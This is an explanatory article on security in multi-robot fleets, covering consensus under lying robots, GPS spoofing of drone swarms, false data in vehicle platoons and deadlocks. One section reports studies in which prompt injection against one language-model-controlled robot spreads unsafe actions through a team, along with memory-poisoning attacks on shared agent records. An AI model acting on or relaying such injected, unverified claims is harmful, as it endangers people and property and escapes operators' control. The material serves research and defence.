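# Security of Multi-Robot Fleets: False Messages, Deadlocks and Agreement Among Robots That May Lie

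## How robots in a fleet coordinate and what an attacker can change

A multi-robot fleet is a group of robots that share a space or a job and coordinate by exchanging messages. Warehouses, robotaxi companies and drone operators run such fleets, the largest with many thousands of machines. Researchers in fleet security study what happens when some messages are false, or when an attacker controls some of the robots or their servers, and what the remaining robots can still do correctly. Securing each robot separately is not enough, because each robot acts on what others send it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that designers assume from the start that some robots in a fleet are compromised, meaning that an attacker controls their software or credentials.

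### Three ways to run a fleet

Warehouses are the clearest case of central control. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of mobile robots in its warehouses by 2025. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes how a robot docks under a shelf of goods and carries it across a grid of marked locations to a workstation, with a central coordinator issuing the tasks. Coordinating software of this kind, called a fleet manager, assigns jobs, routes and rights of way. The robots have to trust it almost completely, and it has to trust each robot's report of its own position because it routes the others around that position.

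VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a recommendation from the German car industry's association for fleets that mix robots of several makes, shows how much a robot may have to trust its fleet manager. The manager keeps the full map of routes, including restrictions such as which robot may use which lane, and sends each robot only the stretch it should drive. A robot therefore cannot tell from its order whether the route uses a lane reserved for others.

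Under the same recommendation, the manager and the robots communicate through a message broker, a server that relays messages between robots, apps and cloud services. Each robot has its own named channels, one for receiving orders and another for reporting its state. An operator can add robots or displays without linking every machine to every other, but everyone has to trust the broker. The robot relies on it to let only the manager publish orders, and the manager relies on it to pass on the robots' reports unaltered. VDA leaves all security measures to whoever configures the broker.

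A robotaxi service also depends on a cloud link, though the car makes the final decisions. When one of Waymo's cars can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to remote staff, and it may use or reject their answer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, all of which were recalled, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The staff rely on the car's pictures being current, and the car relies on the answer coming from real staff and, unless it can check for itself, on the answer being right. The pictures and answers pass through servers that hold the same position as a warehouse broker.

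Other operators describe a similar division of labour. Interiano (2026) told a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and that they make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. May Mobility wrote in a letter published with Interiano's that it requires both ends of a connection to a vehicle to prove their identity to each other with certificates.

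A drone swarm may have neither manager nor broker. Each drone exchanges messages by radio with the drones in range, and some may relay findings over several hops to a base station. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) describes search teams that do this. Every drone has to trust its neighbours' reports, and when a message arrives over several hops, it also has to trust each drone that relayed it. There is no central server for an attacker to take over, but *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the radio links give attackers a way in.

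### The plain averaging rule

Robots without a manager need some procedure for settling on a common heading, altitude or meeting point. Researchers call such a procedure consensus: by exchanging messages, the robots come to hold the same value or decision. In the simplest version each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted mean of its own value and its neighbours' values:

$$x_i(t+1) = w_{ii}\,x_i(t) + \sum_{j \in N_i} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

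Here $x_i(t)$ is robot $i$'s value after round $t$, $N_i$ is the set of robots it receives messages from, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. In *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) give simple weights that require no knowledge of the wider network. A robot with $d$ neighbours gives each value, including its own, the weight $1/(1+d)$. With these weights, the robots in a fixed network converge on one value, provided that information from at least one robot can reach all the others.

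Suppose four honest robots, which follow their program correctly, hold the values 10, 12, 14 and 16, and every robot hears every other. Left alone, they all hold 13 after one round. Now add a fifth robot that always reports 100. With equal weights of one fifth, each honest robot computes

$$\frac{10+12+14+16+100}{5} = 30.4$$

The honest robots' value rises to 44.3 in the next round and 55.5 in the one after. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, so after $t$ rounds the honest robots hold $100 - 69.6 \times 0.8^{\,t-1}$, which is 90.7 after ten rounds and 99.0 after twenty. All five robots converge to 100, regardless of the four honest starting values.

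*Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that a group which averages in this way converges to the value of a single member that never changes its own, under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs needed. The layout of the network affects the speed. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) shows that in a star network, a stubborn hub pulls all the others directly, while a stubborn robot at the edge has to move the hub first and takes longer to reach the same result. Two stubborn robots that disagree prevent the group from reaching consensus. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that the stubborn members alone still determine where everyone ends up, so the honest robots' starting values have no effect. If a sixth robot in the example always reported 0, the four honest robots would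 settle at 50.

A robot that repeats 100 forever is easy to notice. If it instead claims 100 only as its starting value and then follows the rule, all five robots will hold 30.4 after one round and stay there, and no message will look out of place. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) calls this a fundamental limitation because only the robot knows its true starting value, so the others can never detect the lie from the messages they exchange. Having each robot discard the most extreme values before averaging limits the damage but does not remove this limitation.

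### What different attackers hold

The weakest attacker is an outsider with a radio and no keys. This attacker can jam the channel with noise so that messages do not arrive, replay a genuine message by recording it and sending it again later, or spoof a message so that it appears to come from someone else. Authentication, which means checking who sent a message and that nobody altered it, defends against spoofing but not against jamming. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026), which studies robots controlled by language models, considers an outsider who needs no radio and makes a false claim by talking to one "entry robot". This attacker cannot command any robot or message the others, so the attack works only if the entry robot accepts the claim and relays it.

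An insider with one robot's keys has no such obstacle. The insider's messages come from a real member of the fleet in the right format, so other robots or the central planner are more likely to act on them. The fifth robot in the averaging example is such an insider.

Several insiders can collude, so a robot that checks one insider's message with another may get another false answer. Theorists usually assume that these insiders know a lot. In the model of LeBlanc and colleagues, the misbehaving robots may know every value in the network, every honest robot's update rule and one another's plans. Most real attackers would know less, but a proof made under this assumption does not depend on attackers lacking information. An attacker with a single machine can come close to the same position through a Sybil attack, posing as many robots to gain influence, unless the fleet can tell invented robots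 from real ones.

An attacker is strongest when they control the fleet manager or the broker. From the manager, they can send every robot a valid order. From the broker, they can drop or delay messages, and can also alter them unless sender and receiver protect them end to end. In either case, the number of honest robots hardly matters, because honest robots carry out the orders they receive. Attacks also differ most from accidents at hubs like these. Pirani and colleagues note that a random fault hits any given one of $n$ nodes with probability $1/n$, which is small in a large fleet, whereas an attacker can pick the node whose loss cuts the network in two.

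### Crashes, lies and the two meanings of F

A crash fault, in which a robot stops for good, is the mildest robot failure in the theory. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) specifies that the robot stays where it crashed and that the other robots cannot detect the crash. A Byzantine robot may behave in any way, including lying and colluding, because of an attack or a fault. It may also stop for good, so a protocol that withstands a given number of Byzantine robots withstands the same number of crashed ones.

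Some Byzantine robots can equivocate, which means telling different robots different things about the same fact. If the fifth robot reports 0 to the robots that hold 10 and 12, and 100 to the robots that hold 14 and 16, then after one round the first pair holds 10.4 and the second pair 30.4. The gap of 20 never closes, and the pairs approach 40 and 60. Equivocation therefore keeps the honest robots from agreeing on any value, whereas the constant lie moved them all to the wrong value.

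A robot cannot equivocate, or tell different neighbours different things, if every neighbour hears the same broadcast. Control theorists call a misbehaving robot with this limitation "malicious", and Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, consider that model generally appropriate for robots that broadcast. Equivocation is a greater concern where robots send separate messages to each peer.

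Guarantees against Byzantine robots hold for up to F of them, but the literature counts F in two ways. In the F-total model, the whole fleet contains at most F Byzantine robots. In the F-local model, each honest robot has at most F Byzantine neighbours, and the fleet as a whole may contain many more. For example, suppose twelve robots form a ring, each hears only the robot on either side, and every third robot is Byzantine. No honest robot has more than one Byzantine neighbour, so the local F is 1, while the total F is 4. When every robot hears every other, as in the five-robot example, the two counts are the same. For exact agreement, the largest F a protocol can withstand depends on the size of the fleet and on whether robots can sign their messages.

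### Four questions about a message

A valid signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender was authorised to send it or whether the message is true, so signatures alone do not make a fleet secure. For example, a delivery robot with valid keys should not be able to give orders to the robot beside it. Even a fleet that handles identity, authorisation and truth correctly may still come to a halt.

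*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a case in which a message came from a genuine, authorised sender but was false. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. No one had broken into the system. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject suggestions, but this car did not reject the agent's. The senator's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances in general. One incident is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it does show that the ability to reject advice helps only when the car can recognise bad advice.

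A fleet can get stuck even when every message is genuine, permitted and true. Robots that wait for one another in a circle are in deadlock, and none can ever move, even if each reports its position accurately. Stricter checks can make stoppages worse. A robot that halts whenever it lacks a valid permission is protected from forged orders, but an attacker can keep it stopped by blocking valid permissions.

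Research systems often leave more than one of the four questions open. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work that found no authentication and no guarantee against Byzantine robots in task allocation, the step in which robots divide up jobs.

### Why robots are not servers

Computer scientists first developed the theory of Byzantine faults for stationary, wired computers. Robots move, so their neighbours keep changing, and the F-local condition has to hold at every moment. For example, two Byzantine drones that start far apart can break a guarantee for F = 1 by flying to the same honest drone.

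Unlike a server, a robot can use its sensors to check what it is told. If it receives a message that an aisle is empty, it can look. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists quorums of independent sensors among the defences that need research. But attackers can also target sensing. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites work on robots that locate themselves relative to one another, where an attack on perception spreads to the whole team's planning.

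Radio contact is intermittent, and from a distance it is hard to tell whether a silent robot is jammed, crashed, or Byzantine and withholding messages. A silent robot may also still be moving. Under the VDA interface, a robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps its order and drives on to the last point that the manager has released.

Robots differ from servers mainly in that they take up space and can collide. A robot that fails may block an aisle as well as stop exchanging messages. A hostile robot can obstruct a path or ram another robot without sending any false message, which is why RoboRebound, a system described in *Safety in Embodied AI*, extends Byzantine fault tolerance to robots. Defences also have to run within the robot's control cycle, and a large model that judges whether a message makes sense is too slow to check every movement.

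Robots may also act on values before the exchange has finished, so LeBlanc and colleagues require the honest robots' values to stay within their original range at every step as well as at the end. If the numbers in the five-robot example are altitudes in metres, four drones that started between 10 and 16 metres have a target of 30.4 metres after one round and may already be climbing when the next message arrives.

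## How false messages steer honest robots

When a drone receives a false altitude by radio, its ordinary software processes the value in several steps before the drone starts to climb. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes the loop that each drone in a distributed swarm runs. The drone reads its own sensors, sends its position and velocity to the others, calculates its distance and relative speed to each neighbour, and uses the results to command its motors. An attacker can put a false value into this loop by forging a message, or by deceiving an honest drone's sensors so that it sends a false position in a correctly signed message.

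The effect of a false message depends on what it describes. A false position changes the spacing a robot keeps, and a false speed changes when it brakes. A falsely reported obstacle makes the robot plan a detour. A false report that a job is done makes it skip the job, and a forged reservation for a stretch of floor can make it wait indefinitely.

### From a reading to a command

Robots rarely act on raw readings. Many run a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading and then corrects its estimate by part of the difference. Lee and Min, in *Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, give each robot a filter of this form:

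$$\text{new estimate} = \text{predicted state} + L \times (\text{reading} - \text{predicted reading})$$

The filter predicts the state from the robot's previous estimate and its latest motor command, and $L$ sets how strongly the filter corrects that prediction. An attacker who adds an error $\alpha$ to the reading moves the next estimate by $L\alpha$. Many detectors monitor the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, so a sudden jump of 10 metres in the reading will probably raise an alarm.

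A slow drift in the reported position may go undetected. Suppose a parked robot's filter corrects a fifth of the residual, the difference between the reported and estimated positions, at each update, and the attacker shifts the reported position by another 10 cm each time. The residual levels off at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 metres, well within ordinary satellite-positioning error. After 100 updates, the estimate is wrong by about 9.5 metres.

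*Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) shows the same weakness in a simulated car. An attacker adds small, sustained errors to the car's speed measurement. The Kalman filter doesn't remove them, so the cruise control computes both its safe distance and its acceleration from the false speed. The gap to the car ahead widens at first, then collapses to nearly zero.

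In a group, each robot's command also depends on its neighbours' states, so errors spread. In an example from Lee and Min, eight robots should meet at a central point but fail to do so when false sensor readings affect four of them.

### A flock held back by a robot that does not exist

Flocking rules, which RoboRebound's designers also attacked, typically add up simple pushes and pulls. Suppose that robot A's goal pulls it forward at 1 m/s², and that any neighbour at a distance $d$ of less than 10 metres pushes it away at $0.5(10-d)$ m/s². An attacker now broadcasts the position of a neighbour 4 metres ahead of A, where there is nothing. A's total acceleration becomes

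$$1 - 0.5(10-4) = -2 \text{ m/s}^2$$

and A backs away from its goal. The push weakens as A retreats, and it balances the pull when $0.5(10-d) = 1$, which gives $d = 8$. If the controller has enough damping to stop A from swinging back and forth, A settles 8 metres from a robot that does not exist, and stays there for as long as the false messages continue.

Suppose an honest robot B follows A under the same rule. B stops 8 metres behind A, where A's push cancels the pull of B's goal. B also pushes A forward by 1 m/s², so A stops closer to the phantom, 6 metres away. B is then 14 metres from the phantom, too far for the phantom to push it. B therefore stops even if it never received the attacker's message.

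The attacker can steer both robots by changing the claimed position, and can also hide a real obstacle. If a stationary robot 4 metres ahead of A claims to be 15 metres ahead, A gets no push away from it as it approaches. Starting from rest, A hits the other robot after 2.8 seconds at 2.8 m/s.

### One drone's false position, another drone's crash

An earlier testing tool, SwarmFlawFinder, looked for weaknesses in drone swarms by adding a hostile drone from outside. Yao and colleagues consider that attack costly and easy to detect. Their own tool, SwarmFuzz, gives one drone in the swarm a false satellite position and searches for the target drone and timing that will make a different drone crash. The attacker in their model cannot read or alter any message between the drones.

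In one simulation, five drones fly towards a destination and drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on the right. False satellite signals make drone 4 drift to the right, which increases its distance from drone 5. The swarm's rule for keeping formation then pulls drone 5 towards drone 4. This pull outweighs the push away from the obstacle, and drone 5 flies into it. Drone 4, the only one with a false position, doesn't touch anything, so an investigator who starts from the crash may not suspect it.

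The 2026 version of the tool ran 100 simulated missions for each combination of control rule, swarm size and position error. No drone collided when there was no attack. The table gives the percentage of missions in which the tool found an attack that made another drone collide or stop making progress.

| Control rule and position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 m | 28 | 42 | 83 |
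| Vicsek, 10 m | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | 75 | 99 | 100 |

Errors this small matter because most defences designed for single drones ignore errors under 10 metres as normal for satellite positioning. The attacks were also short, averaging 8 seconds against the Vicsek rule and 1.15 seconds against the Olfati-Saber rule.

These percentages are for an attacker who knows the route and the control rule and can rehearse in a simulator. For five drones under the Vicsek rule with a 10-metre error, an attacker who chose the drone and timing at random succeeded in only 8% of missions. The simulations also left out wind. Larger swarms were more vulnerable partly because they were more crowded, since every swarm started within the same 50-metre range regardless of size.

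Some crashes involved a longer chain of events. In one, under the Olfati-Saber rule, a spoofed drone moved away and drew a neighbour towards an obstacle. The neighbour stopped, hemmed in by the drones around it, and another drone then flew into it. Neither drone that crashed had received a false satellite signal.

The spoofed drone reports the same false position to the whole swarm, so the other drones already agree on what it reported. As Yao and colleagues point out, protocols that make robots agree on a drone's report therefore do not help.

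### Moving the whole swarm at once

A swarm can often catch one false satellite position by comparing the reported positions with distances that the drones measure by radio. The check fails if the attacker shifts every drone's position by the same amount $c$, because $(z_i + c) - (z_j + c) = z_i - z_j$ for any two positions $z_i$ and $z_j$, so the distances still match. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) reproduced one such check in simulation. The check flagged a slow drift shared by all the drones 1.7% of the time, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

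Inertial sensors can reveal the drift. A monitor that compared them with the satellite readings caught the attack in all 20 simulated runs at each drift speed tested, though it also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. To work out where they are after an alarm, the drones need some among them to have an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. With such references, the simulated swarm located its other drones with a median error of 0.39 metres while the satellite positions were off by about 10 metres. The method fails if the attacker controls most of the references.

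GNSS-WASP carries out this attack, and its developers tested it with a radio prototype on commercial receivers. The system uses a separate transmitter for each satellite, placed a few kilometres from the swarm. Two receivers about 10 metres apart kept their relative distance with an average error of 0.97 metres while the attack moved them.

Such nearby transmitters leave a trace, however, as Park and Yoo show in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026). A real satellite's signal reaches the swarm as an almost flat wave, but the wave from a transmitter at distance $d$ is curved, so a drone $q$ metres from the swarm's centre receives it late by $q^2/(2d)$, measured as distance. For a drone 45 metres out and a transmitter 5 km away, the delay is 20 cm, and the attacker cannot remove it by changing the transmitter's timing.

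In simulation, 16 drones that pooled their measurements detected the attack in 13–60% of ten-second windows when flying straight, and in every window when turning in formation with precise receivers. The countermeasure proposed with GNSS-WASP detected it in at most 5% of windows. An attacker can still avoid detection by moving the transmitters farther away.

### False speeds and distances on the road

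Vehicles in a platoon drive close behind one another and exchange positions, speeds and accelerations by radio. In the simulations of *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the fifth car received false messages that placed the three vehicles it was following 80 metres ahead of their true positions. It sped up to close a gap that did not exist and hit the fourth car 53 seconds after the attack began. In another run, the speeds it received for the vehicles ahead were a tenth of the true values, and it slowed sharply. The sixth car, which the attacker had not targeted, reached the 600-metre mark 3.87 seconds late.

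Whether a disturbance affects cars further back more or less depends on string stability, which *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) defines as the property that disturbances do not grow as they travel down the line. If every car brakes 10% harder than the one in front, braking of 1 m/s² becomes 2.6 m/s² ten cars later. If every car brakes 10% more gently, it shrinks to 0.35 m/s². An attacker who can disturb only one car therefore does far more damage in a platoon without string stability.

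*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) traced individual false messages through to a crash in a larger traffic simulation. Each simulated car has a component that chooses among the speeds its safety applications request. In every attack case, this component chose some requests that came from false messages. One car was moving at 0.57 m/s behind a stationary vehicle that reported a false speed. The car accelerated and hit the vehicle at 6.57 m/s.

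False speed and acceleration reports raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. Flooding the channel with 234,637 messages, the most of any attack, resulted in 65 collisions, so the content of the messages mattered much more than their number. But the paper links only 17 collisions in the false-speed case directly to the attack. Some of the others may have happened because the attack rearranged traffic, or by chance.

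### When one robot's text becomes another's instruction

In some experimental fleets, each robot plans with a large language model, and the robots coordinate in plain text. The same channel carries observations, suggestions, approvals and requests, and a model may act on any of them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text or images that a model processes. The injected instructions spread from one robot's model to others through shared parts of their prompts.

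*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far unsafe instructions spread through a simulated robot team. The attacker talked to one robot in a team that was patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital or escorting dangerous cargo. Of 832 unsafe actions, such as leaving an assigned zone or filming in a private area, the first robot triggered 38.5% directly. The other 61.5% followed messages that other robots had forwarded, and 10.3% came after five or more hops.

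Models that resist direct attacks did not stop false messages from spreading. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study though now an old one, scored 100 out of 100 for refusing unsafe requests, but the attack still scored 0.62 for spread to the other robots, on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that a model that would refuse a stranger's request to enter a closed zone may believe a false claim that the zone is now open when a teammate repeats it in a status report.

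The way a team communicates can greatly affect how much harm an attacker does. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, which the same group published three months later, simulated a patrol of six ground robots and three drones under two designs. In the first, a central planner proposed a plan and the robots then discussed it among themselves. In the second, robots could send feedback only to the planner, which then assigned the work. With the model Qwen3, an outsider who talked to a single robot caused on average 8.8 of 9 possible violations under the first design and 0.6 under the second.

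A central planner helps less against an insider. When the attacker controlled one robot, the planner design reduced violations from 3.6 to 0.8 out of 8 with Qwen3, but only from 6 to 4.6 with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. A weak model may accept feedback because it comes from a real team member. Each of these averages covers only five runs. Teams without any planner did worst overall, but the study tested them on different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

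Safety rules in each robot's prompt made the robots better at refusing direct requests, raising their average security score from 65.5 to 91.4. The figures of 8.8 and 3.6 violations come from robots that already had these rules.

A gate that checks claims between robots worked better. It looks for support for each message in local inspections or the planner's verified records. If it finds none, it delivers the message with a warning that the claim is not proof of clearance or approval. Across six combinations of design and attacker, all with Qwen3, the gate cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. The largest drop in percentage points was against outsiders on the air and ground patrol, from 87.5% to 37.5%. Against an insider on the same patrol, the rate fell only from 66.7% to 54.2%.

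The gate only flags unverified claims, so a model can still act on them. Blocking them would be safer, but many true reports also lack proof, and a team that ignored every unproven report could hardly coordinate.

### False claims in shared memory

A message affects the robots that receive it, but a record in shared memory can mislead robots that join months later. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines how an insider can poison such a memory in teams of AI agents that answer questions together. The agents receive records of earlier tasks, with a note that the team kept each record because it had "reached a verified successful outcome". But a team can finish a task successfully even if some of the statements made along the way were false.

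Robots with the same kind of memory would have the same problem. Suppose a compromised warehouse robot completes a delivery and notes in the record that the obstacle sensor in aisle 7 gives false alarms. Because the delivery succeeded, the record stays in memory. Weeks later, an honest robot retrieves the record and disregards a real alarm, even if the operators have since removed the compromised robot.

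Deleting the record may not be enough. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that even after a database is restored, any model that has already read the false claim still has it in its context, the text it is currently working from. That model can repeat the claim to others or write it back into memory. The paper proposes rolling back the models' contexts together with the database and repairing conclusions that rested partly on the false claim.

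Researchers have tested few such repairs on robots. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, which catalogued 58 attacks and 61 defences up to August 2026, lists long-term memory and trust between robots among the least studied areas.

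## How robots deadlock and how an attacker can cause it

A false message can send a robot to the wrong place or make it wait. In a deadlock, robots wait for one another in a cycle. Small delays or conflicting rules can cause this without an attacker, and an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses.

### Four robots at a crossing

The term "deadlock" became prominent in computer science in the 1970s, in work on how programs share a computer's resources. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applies to warehouses four conditions that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971. A deadlock needs all four at once:

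1. Exclusive use: only one robot at a time can occupy a given piece of floor.
2. Holding while waiting: a robot keeps the floor it stands on while it waits for the next piece.
3. No forced release: nothing can take that floor away from the robot.
4. Circular waiting: the robots form a closed chain in which each one waits for floor that the next one holds.

*Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes a standard deadlock in which four vehicles enter a crossing and each needs space that another occupies. For example, four robots that keep to the right and drive straight on might meet at a crossing made up of four squares. Each has entered its first square and needs a second one to get across, but another robot occupies it.

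| Robot | Stands in | Needs next | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | south-east | north-east | westbound |
| Westbound | north-east | north-west | southbound |
| Southbound | north-west | south-west | eastbound |
| Eastbound | south-west | south-east | northbound |

A wait-for graph has an arrow from each robot to the robot it is waiting for:

$$\text{northbound} \to \text{westbound} \to \text{southbound} \to \text{eastbound} \to \text{northbound}$$

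The arrows form a cycle, and the robots are deadlocked because each square has room for only one robot. A cycle can be harmless if some resources are interchangeable. Suppose robot X stands in a parking bay and waits for either of two chargers. Robot Y uses one charger and waits for the bay, while a third robot uses the other charger. X and Y are waiting for each other, but X can move as soon as the third robot leaves.

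Removing any one of the four conditions rules out deadlock. Exclusive use can't be removed, because two robots can't occupy the same floor, but each of the other three conditions can. If every robot has to book both squares before it enters, no robot holds one square while waiting for another. If a robot can reverse out, it can give up the square it holds. Limiting the crossing to three robots prevents circular waiting, because at least one robot always has an empty square or an exit ahead of it, as long as the exits stay clear.

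Robots in a livelock keep moving but get no closer to their goals. Müller gives the example of two storage machines that head for the same shelf, back away to let each other through, and repeat this forever. Robots in congestion make slow progress, and the queue eventually clears. A fleet manager that checks only whether robots are moving will miss a livelock, and one that treats every long wait as a deadlock will keep rerouting robots that only needed more time.

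### Plans that fail when one robot is late

Many fleet managers plan by multi-agent path finding, which gives every robot a route and a timetable so that no two robots are in the same place at once. The timetable assumes every robot is on time. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two robots. Robot 1's destination is a junction that robot 2 has to pass through. If both are on time, robot 2 passes first and both finish in two turns. If robot 2 is one turn late, robot 1 may reach the junction first and stay there, as its plan requires, and robot 2 can never get past.

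The manager can avoid this by fixing the order in which robots use each shared point, without fixing the times. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) does this with an Action Dependency Graph, which records which movements have to finish before each movement can start. Robots report every movement they finish, and the manager lets a robot start its next movement only after receiving the reports that movement depends on. In the example, robot 1 would wait until robot 2 had reported leaving the junction. A cycle in this kind of graph means deadlock (*BTPG-max*, 2025), so the manager must not create one when it changes the order.

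The method prevents collisions and deadlocks however long a robot is delayed, provided the delay is finite. The guarantee does not cover a robot that never finishes a movement or never reports it. A finite delay can also hold up other robots, because some wait for the late one and others wait for them. In extreme cases, the delay affects the whole fleet.

To reduce the delay, the manager can change the order of robots at a junction or plan new routes. Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, trained a neural network to predict whether new routes would save time, using signs such as how many robots are waiting and how far behind schedule they are. On a dataset of 12,000 experiments, the method achieved up to 94.6% of the time saving possible from replanning. If the manager replans at every step, the computing time adds up and the robots may end up in a livelock.

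Robots can also repair a plan among themselves. In one protocol from Fioravantes and colleagues, each robot checks the positions next to it before it moves and lets a delayed robot go first. If one robot is late by one turn, the fleet finishes at most one turn late. To handle a delay of $k$ turns, each robot must check positions up to $k$ steps away, and a longer delay can still cause a deadlock. In another protocol, robots leave markers at the points they pass, and each robot counts the markers to know when it may go.

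### Rules and controllers that make every robot wait

Robots without a manager need rules for who goes first. *A-DRIVE* (2022) describes cars that use a first-come, first-served rule and reach an intersection at almost the same moment. Each car may conclude that the others came first, so all of them yield. The rule "give way to the robot on your right" decides who goes first whenever two robots meet on crossing paths. But if one robot waits at each of the four entrances to a crossing, every robot has another on its right, so each one waits and the wait-for graph is the same cycle as in the table.

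The survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) attributes many deadlocks at doorways and in corridors to symmetry, meaning that robots with the same abilities in the same situation make the same choice. It measures symmetry by the angle between two robots' relative position and their relative velocity, which is close to zero when they are about to meet head-on or reach a doorway together. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses a similar measure to detect a coming deadlock, and the robots then change their speeds slightly so that one arrives first.

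A robot can also get stuck because of its own safety controller. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, study controllers that combine a pull towards the goal with a control barrier function, a safety condition that limits how fast a robot may approach others. Suppose two robots face each other on an open floor, and each one's goal lies directly behind the other. Both would like to drive at 1 m/s, and their centres have to stay at least 1 metre apart. If the safety condition lets the distance $d$ shrink by at most $d-1$ metres per second, and each robot takes half of that, each drives at

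$$v = \min\left(1, \frac{d-1}{2}\right) \text{ m/s}$$

Once the robots are 3 metres apart, the safety condition sets their speed, and $t$ seconds later the distance between them is $1 + 2e^{-t}$ metres. After 5 seconds, they are 1.3 cm from the minimum distance and have almost stopped. There is free floor on both sides, but neither the goal nor the safety condition makes them move sideways, so they avoid a collision but never reach their goals.

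A small random push usually separates deadlocked robots, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the deadlock won't return. Their controller calculates a risk value from the positions and speeds of nearby robots. As the risk rises, the controller temporarily rotates the direction of the goal, so the robot starts to drive around the other one.

### Preventing, avoiding and clearing deadlocks

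Müller compares three strategies for two robots that approach a set of narrow aisles from opposite ends. Prevention makes each aisle one-way, so the robots never meet head-on, but some have to take detours. With avoidance, the aisles stay two-way and a traffic light admits one robot at a time, which requires up-to-date information about which robot is inside. Detection and recovery lets the robots meet, and then one reverses or takes another route.

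Deadlock prevention can be fast as well as simple. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding*, simulated warehouses of the Chinese shopping platform Meituan. Their planner divides the floor into one-way loops, which robots follow until a rule lets them leave early for their destinations. Combined with a new method of assigning deliveries, the planner took 83.77% of the time that Meituan's deployed system needed, and it matched that system's throughput with 60% of the robots. Part of the gain may come from the assignment method rather than from deadlock prevention.

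Many planners that guarantee freedom from deadlock assume that every robot can reach its goal even if all the others stand still. Meituan's warehouse doesn't meet this condition. A common alternative plans routes in order of priority, but the routes planned first may leave a low-priority robot with no route.

*Standby-Based Deadlock Avoidance Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (Yamauchi, Miyashita and Sugawara, 2022) avoids deadlock by letting robots wait only at points that can be blocked without cutting the network in two. The robots record their routes and waiting points in a shared table, which only one robot can use at a time.

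Müller also trained robots by reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards, and compared them with robots that followed fixed rules. The trained robots did better in complex, crowded layouts. Where robots had plenty of room, the fixed rules were still competitive and needed less computing.

### When two vendors' rules conflict

Two rules that are each correct can cause a deadlock when robots following different rules meet. Suppose fleets from two vendors share a narrow aisle. In fleet A, a loaded robot goes before an empty one, and in fleet B, the first to arrive goes first. An empty robot from fleet A reaches the aisle just before a loaded robot from fleet B coming the other way. A's robot waits because the other is loaded, and B's robot waits because the other came first. If instead A's robot is the loaded one and arrives second, both claim the right of way, drive in and stop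 face to face.

Under the VDA 5050 interface, a single fleet manager would make this decision. The manager has to detect and resolve deadlocks, but VDA 5050 leaves the method, including any priority rules, to whoever builds the manager. The interface does not cover coordination between two managers.

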